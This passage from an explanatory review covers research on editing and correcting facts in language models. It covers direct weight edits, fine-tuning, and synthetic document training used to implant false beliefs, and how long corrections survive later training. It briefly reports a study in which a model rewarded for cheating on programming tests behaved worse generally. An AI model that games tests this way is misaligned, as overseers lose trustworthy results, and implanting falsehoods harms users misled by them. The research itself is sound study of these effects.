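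Cao and colleagues' own method does not change the weights. Instead, it adjusts the model's internal activity whenever a detector classifies a question as concerning the edited fact. LLaMA2-7B kept the new answer at least 97 percent of the time when prompts cast doubt on it, but its scores on combined questions were still only 7 and 25 percent.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

A developer can also fine-tune the model on the right answer, written as a question and reply or as a passage of text. Developers can do this with their existing training tools, without finding where the model stores the fact. But the model may learn only the wording of the examples. After Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the model gave the new answer to 97 percent of the direct questions but only 9 percent of the paraphrases.

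Training on running text can also leave a model worse at recalling facts that come late in a passage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages that each contained several facts, then asked about the facts in the order they had appeared. Between the beginning and the end of a passage, scores fell by as much as 38 percent on a measure of similarity in meaning and 56 percent on a measure of similarity in wording.

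The facts were in the weights, but the models needed the preceding text to recall them. When Zhou and colleagues put that text back in front of the question, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. They made sure the text did not contain the answer.

They call this "context reliance" and attribute it to how models are trained. When a model predicts the next word, attention blends the preceding tokens into one internal state, and the training step ties the new answer to the whole blend. If part of the blend is missing later, the state changes and the model can revert to its older associations. Zhou and colleagues proved this for a simplified model after one training step, using a text with one relevant token and one incidental token. If a developer trains a model on an article that describes the drought before giving the police figures, the model might answer 24 after a paragraph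 about the drought but 183 when a user asks the question alone.

Two obvious remedies failed. Splitting the passages into separate sentences helped slightly with later facts but hurt earlier ones, perhaps because the model could no longer tell what words such as "he" and "it" referred to. Paraphrasing the passages lowered recall at every position. Zhou and colleagues had more success with an extra penalty during training:

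$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\Big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\Big\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\Big)$$

The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to compare the model's prediction from all the preceding text with its prediction from only the last *k* tokens. The model therefore has to learn to predict without the distant context. This penalty and a second one that protects unrelated knowledge together reduced the drop in wording scores from 41.8 to 22.9 percent.

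Training on whole passages can teach a model the consequences of a correction better than direct edits do, despite context reliance. On multi-step reasoning questions, Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama3 scored 71.7, compared with 42.0 for ROME, 40.2 for AlphaEdit, 33.8 for MEMIT and 29.2 for the unedited model. In Cao and colleagues' tests of LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, fine-tuning scored no more than 5 percent on combined questions, well below ROME on the easier measure. The models and tests differed, but Zhou and colleagues attribute their result to training on complete texts instead of isolated answers. The training text therefore seems to matter more than the choice of fine-tuning as a method.

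### Training on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, proposed ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and criticised and revised them.

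For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Each set cost about $80 to generate with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and about $16 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and used the combined data to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that had already been through post-training. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

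Of the documents' properties, variety had the largest effect on the model's answers to indirect questions. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of distinct instructions they used. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. The model answered direct questions about equally well in every case, but it applied the fact in related reasoning much more often after training on varied documents. Zhou and colleagues' paraphrases may have failed for a similar reason, since a paraphrase usually keeps the same facts together. Stating the fact directly and consistently also helped, whereas realistic style and credible sources mattered little.

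A model trained only on documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up where it does not belong. One model, trained on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by adding the web texts and by starting each synthetic document with a short marker that the model saw but did not have to predict. The model then learned to raise the subject after the marker, so it could learn the fact without mentioning it everywhere. They also found that asking a model about its surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact, because the documents had described it as surprising. Correction documents should therefore present the true figure as ordinary information.

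Repeating the old falsehood under a warning is also risky. Slocum and colleagues placed a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. In another version, they listed exactly which claims were false. These warnings weakened belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could identify the documents as false when asked. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes the same problem, known as "negation neglect", with documents labelled as fiction before and after the text.

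Instructing the model to pretend the false facts were true did work as a warning. After Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations with this instruction, it did not believe the false facts when the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that the model learned to play a role and kept its own beliefs separate.

People, by contrast, remembered corrections best in Wahlheim and colleagues' experiments when they saw the false detail alongside the true one. The comparison is inexact, because the documents in Slocum and colleagues' tests included a long argument for the false claim after a statement that it was false. Even so, a developer correcting the bushfire figure would do better to write documents that give the figure as 24 throughout than to train the model on the old posts with a label attached.

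### What to check before testing durability

Six checks show whether a correction has reached beyond the examples that taught it.

| Check | Example for the bushfire figure | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | How many people did police charge over fires allegedly lit on purpose? | The correction did not take |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words or another language | The model learned a form of words |
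| Unrelated facts | Questions about other fires, or about Australian politics | The correction damaged other knowledge |
| Indirect consequences | Plan a fire-prevention budget using the police figures | The model can repeat the fact but not use it |
| Challenge | "Are you sure? I read that it was 183." | The old belief is still available |
| Internal representation | A probe that separates true statements from false ones | The model may be going along with the correction |

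Developers should run the same tests on an uncorrected copy of the model, for the same reasons as when measuring retention. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* proposes also testing a model that has only been told the false fact in its system prompt. If that model passes a test, the test can't show that training has changed a belief. In the results the paper discusses, prompted models did fairly well on multiple-choice questions and worse on open-ended ones, so developers shouldn't rely on multiple-choice tests alone, even though they are easy to score.

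The check on unrelated facts has to cover more than a few neighbouring questions. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to compare models trained on false facts with models trained on neutral information. Training on false facts made true and false statements harder to separate in general. A correction made with true documents may not have this effect, but this needs to be tested.

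Refusals also need a separate count. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's training data ended, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the trained model about a fifth of the time. The researchers scored only the answers that took a side. A score calculated this way can look high even when the model often gives no answer.

### How far three methods got

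Slocum and colleagues set out to measure what they call belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They sorted their 24 false facts into four classes.

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | New Zealand has a third main island between North and South |
| Subtly wrong | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
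| False event before the training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| False event after the training data ended | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad government in December 2024 failed |

The researchers implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: prompting, direct editing and training on synthetic documents. For prompting, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the best. For direct editing, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to insert them into the model.

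They first checked whether the model used the false fact. One such fact was that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of the usual 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false fact or the true one. The prompted and document-trained models usually followed the false fact, except where it contradicted basic knowledge, while the AlphaEdit models mostly did not.

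Prompting thus matched document training as long as nobody questioned the fact, but the two methods differed in three tests that challenged it. In the first, a system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In the second, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the implanted fact. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

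| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the fact in tasks and reasoning | Usually succeeded | Mostly failed | Usually succeeded |
| Told that its training was false | Belief fell sharply | Failed | Belief fell slightly |
| Finding errors in supporting text | Often rejected the fact | Failed | Held, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave up the fact | Failed | Held for most classes |

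The answers about Kansas, where voters had in fact defeated the amendment, show the difference. When the models were told to distrust their training, the document-trained model still said that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model said that voters had rejected it. In the debate, the document-trained model conceded that the issue was complicated but kept to the false result. The prompted model ended by apologising for a story that did not make sense.

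AlphaEdit did poorly partly because it is designed to link a short subject to a short answer, while the facts Slocum and colleagues inserted were whole stories. If they left out the surrounding detail, the model could not connect the separate claims. If they included it, the edit attached the answer to the detail as well as to the subject. Adding more reworded versions of each claim did not consistently help. AlphaEdit might do better with a single number such as the bushfire figure, but ROME and MEMIT scored low on combined questions, which suggests that the model would still have trouble with the consequences of a correction.

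More reasoning did not undo the document training. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before answering, and prompted it to look for contradictions. Belief stayed about the same as the reasoning grew to 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. The model switched between the true and false versions in at most a tenth of cases, tending to move towards the truth on implausible facts and towards the falsehood on plausible ones. In tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. This is somewhat encouraging for developers who want a true correction to survive argument, although future models may learn to examine their own beliefs more closely.

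The probe results were less clear. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then tested them on the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probes usually classed the false statement as true and the real fact as false. Yet the prompted models abandoned the implanted facts when challenged, so passing the probe test does not show that a belief will hold.

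The classifiers that missed the most plausible falsehoods were stricter probes, trained on other implanted facts. They missed all five falsehoods from after the training data ended and three of the five from before. Even where they succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief, because they responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used far more words expressing surprise than web texts do.

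### Why some facts stayed brittle

The original model's probabilities predicted fairly well which facts could be implanted successfully. Before implanting anything, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. That probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The model's ratings of how plausible each fact was were less accurate predictors.

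A fact that contradicts basic knowledge probably stays brittle because it conflicts with so much else in the weights. A model was trained on accounts of planets, tides and satellites that all fit an inverse square law of gravity. Documents about an inverse cube law teach it a different formula but leave most of this other knowledge in place. The model recalls the new formula when given a physics problem, but when asked to find errors, it compares the formula with everything else it has learned.

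Other results fit this explanation. Slocum and colleagues showed the model full descriptions of both the false world and the real one and asked which was more likely. In this test, neither prompting nor document training produced much belief in the least plausible facts. These facts also needed more varied evidence. One was that programmers commonly use a comment reading "ignore below", which most reviewers then obey. When the model read 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 different ones, belief in this fact fell from 80 to 50 percent, while belief in more plausible facts did not fall.

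Before correcting a real error, a developer can use the same measurement to see how much probability the model already gives the true answer. If it gives some, a few thousand documents may be enough, since models usually came to believe Slocum and colleagues' facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. If it gives almost none, as with a myth repeated throughout the pretraining data, the correction will probably need more documents and should be put through the challenge tests before anyone relies on it.

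### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Document training needs a separate run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to train a model, Qwen3-8B, once so that it would believe any fact later placed in a marked part of its prompt. This training raised belief in unfamiliar facts from 0.09 to 0.86. In the training data, each document followed the fact it was about. Some of the marked facts were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the marking as a sign of falsehood. The training also included ordinary instructions with no fact or an irrelevant one.

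The low starting figure reflects a strict test, in which an answer counted as belief only if it used the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On a related set of 80 facts, the original model followed the prompt in 30 percent of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent. Citing the prompt is a failure if researchers want the model to hold the belief as its own, but it is often fine when the aim is to correct an error.

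Sutradhar and Roger compared their shared model with 25 others, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The shared model came close to the individually trained ones for most classes of fact on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. In a push-back test, a user first said that reliable sources contradicted the model's answer, then that authoritative references stated the opposite, and told it to correct itself. The shared model kept the fact more often than an ordinary prompted model but less often than the model trained on that fact alone.

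A likely reason is that the shared model's weights store a tendency to accept marked facts rather than the fact itself. The marked fact and the user's objection are then just conflicting pieces of text in the same context. A model trained on thousands of documents about the fact has the fact in its weights too, which can counter the objection.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using the marked fact without naming the prompt as its source. This raised belief under push-back, though not to the level of the individually trained models. The reward makes the scores harder to interpret, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. They therefore looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. Few such words appeared when the trained model used a marked fact, about as few as when it recalled true facts.

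The shared model's one clear advantage was that it kept most of its ability to tell real people, places and things from fictional ones. The individually trained models had lost much of this ability when Sutradhar and Roger asked each model which were real. All the models still scored about as well as the original on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. A correction that survives an argument is of limited use if the model has become less able to recognise what is real, so a developer who trains on synthetic documents should test both whether the correction holds and whether the model can still make that distinction.

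## Testing a correction after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks

A company that has corrected the bushfire figure will probably keep training the model on unrelated tasks, such as customer-service dialogues or maths problems. In experiments, this kind of training has often removed directly edited facts, while most of the facts the model learned in pretraining survived.

### How to run the test

The developer first asks the model questions about the corrected fact to confirm that the correction works. The developer then fine-tunes the model on data that never mention the fact, so that any loss of the correction will be decay, and asks the same questions again.

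Besides the uncorrected copy needed to calculate retention, the developer should test a set of facts the model already knew, to see whether fine-tuning removes corrections more easily than other knowledge. If it removes a third of each, the correction method is not the problem. It also helps to test at several points during fine-tuning, since Palit and colleagues found that recall can collapse and partly return within one training run.

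The edit flip ratio follows each edit separately instead of averaging over all of them:

$$\text{edit flip ratio} = \frac{\text{edits that worked at first but failed after fine-tuning}}{\text{edits that worked at first}}$$

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 edits and 900 of them work. After fine-tuning, 180 of those 900 fail, and 30 of the 100 that had failed now work. The flip ratio is 180/900, or 20 percent. The overall success rate falls by only 15 points, from 90 to 75 percent, because the 30 new successes offset part of the loss.

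With multiple-choice questions, some flips are only lucky guesses that the model fails to repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. If accuracy is *a* before training and *a′* after it, and each question has *k* options, the share of all questions that flip from right to wrong by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

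This assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the options and guesses anew each time. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent with four options, the formula gives (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2 percent of the questions. The developer would subtract this 2 percent from the observed flips.

### How many edits survived

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, the conference version of the 2025 paper on unrelated fine-tuning. They tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. They edited GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, and dropped a DeepSeek model because its edits worked too poorly even before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the edited models with LoRA, with a close variant called DoRA, or by changing all the weights ("full" fine-tuning).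 The main training data were commonsense reasoning questions.

The edits came from two standard collections. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's most likely one. On CounterFact, which consists largely of invented changes to real facts, the new answer only has to become more likely than the old one. These are the success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits, in percent.

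| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

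The paper gives identical Llama 2 figures for MEMIT in its zsRE and CounterFact results, so one of the two entries must be a mistake. The figures fit better with the neighbouring zsRE results.

AlphaEdit made far more successful edits to Llama 2 than MEMIT did, but fine-tuning then undid far more of them. Fine-tuning with LoRA cut AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.23 to 50.45 percent. With 100 edits, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35 percentage points and MEMIT's by 10. A developer who compared the two methods only right after editing would have overestimated AlphaEdit's advantage.

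Full fine-tuning removed most of the edits from Llama 2 but few from GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GPT-J keeps edits better because its edited matrices are larger. The models may also have learned different amounts during fine-tuning, because they were trained with standard settings and not all stopped at the same score.

The results for MEND were more uniform. After 1,000 zsRE edits and DoRA fine-tuning, all four models kept between 73 and 77 percent of their original success rate. Llama 3.1, the newest model, started with the highest rate, 82.15 percent, and fell to 63.44 percent. On CounterFact, MEND's edits almost never worked even before fine-tuning, so there were almost no successful edits for it to undo.

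Some edits survived fine-tuning, and a few became more effective. Full fine-tuning raised MEMIT's success rate in GPT2-XL by about three points. In one case, Cheng and colleagues had tried to change the model's answer about the native language of the writer Symeon of Polotsk from Russian to French. The edited model still answered Russian, but after fine-tuning on unrelated data it answered French. They suggest that edits made in the same batch can suppress each other, and that fine-tuning sometimes removes the suppressing edit.

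The edits that lasted tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" and "piano", while some that disappeared had rare ones. This pattern rests on a handful of examples, and the answers that disappeared also included "Philadelphia" and "Poland", which aren't rare. After an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, the fine-tuned model answered London, much as Wen and Zhang's model ended up answering Intel.

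Cheng and colleagues introduced the flip ratio, but their published values don't agree with their success rates. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, they report a flip ratio of 25.27 percent, meaning that LoRA undid about a quarter of the successful edits. Yet the success rate fell from 89.81 to 49.97 percent, which would require LoRA to undo at least 44 percent of them. For 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the success rate was 100 percent before and after LoRA, but the flip ratio was 3 percent instead of zero. They seem to have used a different standard for a successful edit in each measure. The success rates are the more reliable measure of the loss.

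The topic of the later training may also matter. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of their tests with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts about many people, places and things. In five of the six, fewer edits survived than after the commonsense questions, by up to 14 points. One possible reason is that learning new facts disturbs old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes this effect for facts that models learned in pretraining. But HotpotQA covers tens of thousands of subjects, and Cheng and colleagues do not describe removing text about the edited ones, so some of the extra loss could come from training text that overrode the edits directly.

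### Corrections compared with facts the model already knew

Wen and Zhang did remove related text, and they also tested facts the model had learned in pretraining. They selected 150 facts for which GPT-2 XL predicted the correct word by a clear margin over the next most likely one. They changed 50 of these to false answers and left the other 100 alone. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, a method related to MEND.

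They then trained the edited models on one of four datasets: 60,000 web documents, 3,000 short factual statements, 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 instructions with answers. They stopped training each model when it reached a set score for its task, so that every edited model learned about the same amount.

When Wen and Zhang made the edits, the model's accuracy on the known facts fell from 100 to about 80 percent, and it stayed near 80 percent through training on all four tasks. Accuracy on the edited facts started at 100 percent and generally fell further than accuracy on the known facts. A copy that had the later training but no edits also kept about 80 percent of its known facts. Perhaps a fifth of the known facts were so weakly stored that any change to the model removed them, while the rest were stable.

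A model's confidence in an edit is a poor predictor of how long the edit will last. Right after a ROME edit, the model gave the inserted false answer an average probability above 0.99. It gave correct answers about known facts an average probability of about 0.6, yet those facts lasted better.

No editing method was the most durable on every task. ROME and MEMIT kept the fewest edits after training on web text, film reviews and instructions, but ROME kept the most after training on short factual statements. Those statements came from the same collection as the edits and had the same form. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to that form. A correction that survives one kind of later training may not survive another, so a developer should test corrections with data similar to what it plans to use for later training.

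The pattern was similar in a newer model, Llama 3 8B, after training on 100,000 instructions.

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Known facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's edits look as durable as known facts in this test, but the losses happened at different times. Most of the losses among known facts occurred when the researchers made the edit, and later training removed few more. The edited facts were all present at that point, but later training removed nearly a fifth of them. With only 50 edited facts, small differences between methods could be due to chance, though the gap between ROME's edits and the known facts is too large for that.

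Ecker and colleagues saw a similar difference between confirmed truths and corrections in people, who may forget a correction while the false claim stays familiar. For models, Wen and Zhang point instead to how the model learned each fact. The pretraining data stated the known facts in many wordings, and the model probably stores them across many layers. An edit usually uses one wording and changes only a few layers.

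### Why later training removes edits

Cheng and colleagues propose that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because the method places them in a null space. If ordinary text hardly uses the directions in that space, edits stored there have little effect on how well the model predicts its new training data. Fine-tuning can therefore overwrite them without making those predictions much worse.

The mathematics of training complicates this account. With the error signal δ and layer input *u* from the account of MEND, and a step size η, an ordinary update changes the output for the edited fact's key, *k*\*, by

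$$(\Delta W)\,k_* = -\eta\,\delta\,(u^{\top}k_*)$$

If the new text had nothing in common with the directions that hold the edit, $u^{\top}k_*$ would be close to zero, and the update would leave the edit intact. Any damage in that case could come from LoRA, because its added weights start with random values that can overlap with any direction. Changes in earlier layers could also alter the key so that it no longer produces the edited answer.

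There is also evidence that AlphaEdit's edits are not confined to a null space at all. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, examined how it computes an edit Δ:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\|\Delta P K_1 - E\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2$$

The first term makes the edit produce the required change *E* for the new facts' keys, $K_1$. The second protects earlier edits, whose keys are $K_p$, and the third penalises large edits. *P* is the null-space projection. In Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues found that the projection blocked only a few dozen directions under the default settings, so nearly all directions stayed open. Switching it off had very little effect on the results, but changing λ, the strength of the size penalty, had a large effect.

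They did not fine-tune the edited models, and *P* may have a larger effect in the models that Cheng and colleagues used. Still, if the null space contributes so little to AlphaEdit's edits, it is unlikely to be the main reason the edits disappear.

The small size of the edits may be a better explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the models' internal activity much further than editing did, across more layers, and in a direction almost at right angles to the edit. Edits that later disappeared had also moved the activity less than edits that lasted. This suggests that fine-tuning overwhelms an edit instead of reversing it, which would also explain why a model often ends up with a third answer. Penalizing large edits might therefore make corrections less durable, though nobody in these studies varied the penalty and retested the edits after fine-tuning.

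An edit may also leave the old fact in the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT write an exaggerated signal into the model's internal state, and that later layers attend to this signal so strongly that they don't retrieve the original fact. Such an edit would fail as soon as the signal weakened or the later layers responded to it differently. The old answer rarely returned in Wen and Zhang's experiments, although this explanation might lead us to expect it. Perhaps fine-tuning damages the new answer before the model can retrieve the old one again.

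If an edit depends on several layers working together, training any of those layers could damage it. Cheng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact edits made with AlphaEdit, and concluded that fine-tuning only the edited layers, or only the unedited ones, removed more edits than fine-tuning all of them. They attribute this to each layer having to change more when fewer layers can change. However, their figures for fine-tuning all the layers of Llama 2 are identical to those in their main results for GPT2-XL after DoRA fine-tuning.

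| Later training of Llama 2 | Success, 100 edits | Success, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited layers only | 66.00% | 57.80% |
| Unedited layers only | 72.00% | 60.30% |
| All layers, as given in this comparison | 98.00% | 90.55% |
| All layers with LoRA, from the main results | 66.00% | 52.40% |
| All layers with DoRA, from the main results | 61.00% | 56.90% |

Training only some of the layers removed no more edits than training all of them did in the main results for Llama 2, so the surprising conclusion that it removes more is probably an error. Training only the unedited layers still removes many edits, and this finding does not depend on the doubtful row. Freezing the edited layers therefore does not always preserve the edits, although Wen and Zhang had some success with this in GPT-2 XL.

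### Larger models and corrections taught by documents

The models in these two studies are small or old, with at most 8 billion weights, and most of the edits replaced true answers with false ones. zsRE contains some exceptions. For example, when asked about Ramalinaceae, a family of lichens, one model named an order of flowering plants. Cheng and colleagues edited the model to give the right order, Lecanorales, but fine-tuning removed the correction. One example cannot show whether true edits last longer on average than false ones.

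It is also unclear whether larger models would retain corrections better. Harmon and colleagues tested whether models of up to 32 billion weights kept their correct answers after ordinary post-training, across almost 30 combinations of model and training. Losses were low to moderate, highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and usually smaller in larger models. *CapTrack* (2026), a broader study of what models lose in post-training, found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting. Both studies concern what models learned in pretraining, so neither shows how long a correction would last.

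The closest test with larger models used documents instead of direct edits. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a programming language called Python 4 and trained models of 12, 31 and 110 billion weights on synthetic documents about it. After the models had general training in following instructions, the researchers fine-tuned them on about 1,000 examples, most of them Python 4 programs. The programs used four of the language's rules but never another four, such as writing AND in capitals. The researchers then tested how often the models used the four missing rules in problems that called for them.

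Models that had never seen the documents almost never used these rules, so they provide a baseline for calculating retention.

| Model size | Tokens of documents | Used the rules before | Used the rules after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 22 million | 47.7% | 9.2% | 20% |
| 12 billion | 40 million | 39.1% | 8.4% | 22% |
| 31 billion | 40 million | 49.2% | 26.2% | 53% |
| 31 billion | 56 million | 59.6% | 24.2% | 41% |
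| 110 billion | 40 million | 40.6% | 10.5% | 26% |
| 110 billion | 200 million | 74.6% | 49.6% | 67% |

The largest model kept the most when it had also had the most document training, but about as little as the smallest when all three were trained on the same 40 million tokens. Its advantage therefore seems to have come more from the extra training than from its size. However, Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and results varied a lot between rules. In the 110-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, use of capitalised operators fell from 64.8 to 21.9 percent, while use of the rule for writing large numbers rose slightly.

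This is a harder test than fine-tuning on an unrelated task, because a model that sees a thousand examples, nearly all in Python 4 and none using a certain rule, may learn to write Python 4 without that rule. After the earlier general instruction training, the models still used the rules in 39 to 75 percent of cases. Their use of the rules wasn't measured before that stage, so we can't tell how much the training had reduced it.

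Two other studies looked at behaviour instead of factual answers. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories in which AI systems behave well or badly, then trained it to reason about maths and code. Afterwards, the stories still affected its answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations, but made little consistent difference in more realistic conversations and tasks.

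Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a belief taught by documents would shape what a model learned later. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can start to behave badly in other ways. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model expressed this belief in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates. They then rewarded it for passing tests, which it could do by cheating. It behaved worse in general than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents, although the belief should have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading.

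In a second experiment, documents linked cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not have. After the same reward training, the model showed that preference more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association that carries through later training, but may fail to replace an old one even when the model passes every test of belief. They used one model and one kind of training. They also ran the belief tests before the reward training, so the experiment does not measure whether the beliefs lasted. Still, a developer correcting a popular myth has to replace an association the model already holds, which the documents failed to do in the first experiment.

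## Testing a correction after many later corrections

A company that maintains a model rarely makes only one correction. After fixing the bushfire figure, it may need to change the name of a minister, the price of a visa and several hundred other facts. Each change alters weights that may hold earlier corrections. If the later corrections concern other subjects, any loss of the earlier ones is decay, as it is after unrelated fine-tuning. But unlike that fine-tuning, each round forces another new fact into the model, and the damage can build up over hundreds of rounds.

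### Plotting accuracy against age

To test for this, a developer repeats the questions for every earlier correction after making each new one. Testing only after every tenth correction saves time. The developer can then plot the share of right answers against a correction's age, which is the number of corrections made since. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this procedure into a benchmark.

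Let *Z*[*t*, *i*] be 1 if the model correctly answers the question about the *i*-th edit at the *t*-th check, and 0 if it doesn't. With a check after every *k* edits, the edit's age is *tk* − *i*. The forgetting curve is the average of *Z* over all edits of the same age, Δ:

$$F(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Z[t,i]\;\big|\;tk-i=\Delta\,\big]$$

The half-life is the age at which the curve first falls to half its starting value, *F*(0). This usually happens between two measured ages, *a* and *b*, so Gu and colleagues draw a straight line between them:

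$$\Delta_{1/2} = a + \frac{F(a)-\tfrac{1}{2}F(0)}{F(a)-F(b)}\,(b-a)$$

The figures in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) are simple enough to work through. A model learned six sets of 500 sentences, one set after another. At the end, its recall of the newest set stood at 100 percent of the initial level. For the older sets, from the second newest to the oldest, the figures were 58.4, 43.5, 34.6, 23.6 and 19.3 percent. The curve passes 50 percent between ages 1 and 2, which gives

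$$\Delta_{1/2} = 1 + \frac{58.4-50}{58.4-43.5}\,(2-1) \approx 1.56$$

The half-life is therefore about one and a half updates, or 780 sentences. Each data point comes from only one set of sentences, so an unusually easy or hard set could shift the result.

Temporal consistency resembles the edit flip ratio, but it gives the share of right answers that survive from one check to the next:

$$TC = 1 - \frac{\text{right answers that are wrong at the next check}}{\text{right answers}}$$

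If a model answers 200 questions correctly at one check and gets 30 of them wrong at the next, its consistency is 0.85. Wrong answers that become right do not affect the score.

### Results for four editing methods

Gu and colleagues made 500 edits in a row to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and checked them after every ten. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods designed for long series of edits, WISE and UltraEdit. WISE keeps its edits in a separate copy of one weight matrix and chooses which copy to use for each question. UltraEdit calculates each change in a single step, after rescaling it with statistics from earlier edits.

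In one test, each edit changed the age of an invented person, for example from 50 to 37. The table gives the share of earlier edits for which the models still answered correctly, averaged over all checks, and then the half-life in edits.

| Model | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0%; none | 3.6%; 52 | 27.5%; 39 | 3.2%; 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0%; none | 3.1%; 82 | 73.3%; 236 | 2.3%; 15 |
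| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.9%; 5 | 3.7%; 25 | 88.5%; 452 | 4.4%; 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 3.4%; 6 | 3.0%; 11 | 97.9%; over 500 | 6.6%; 95 |

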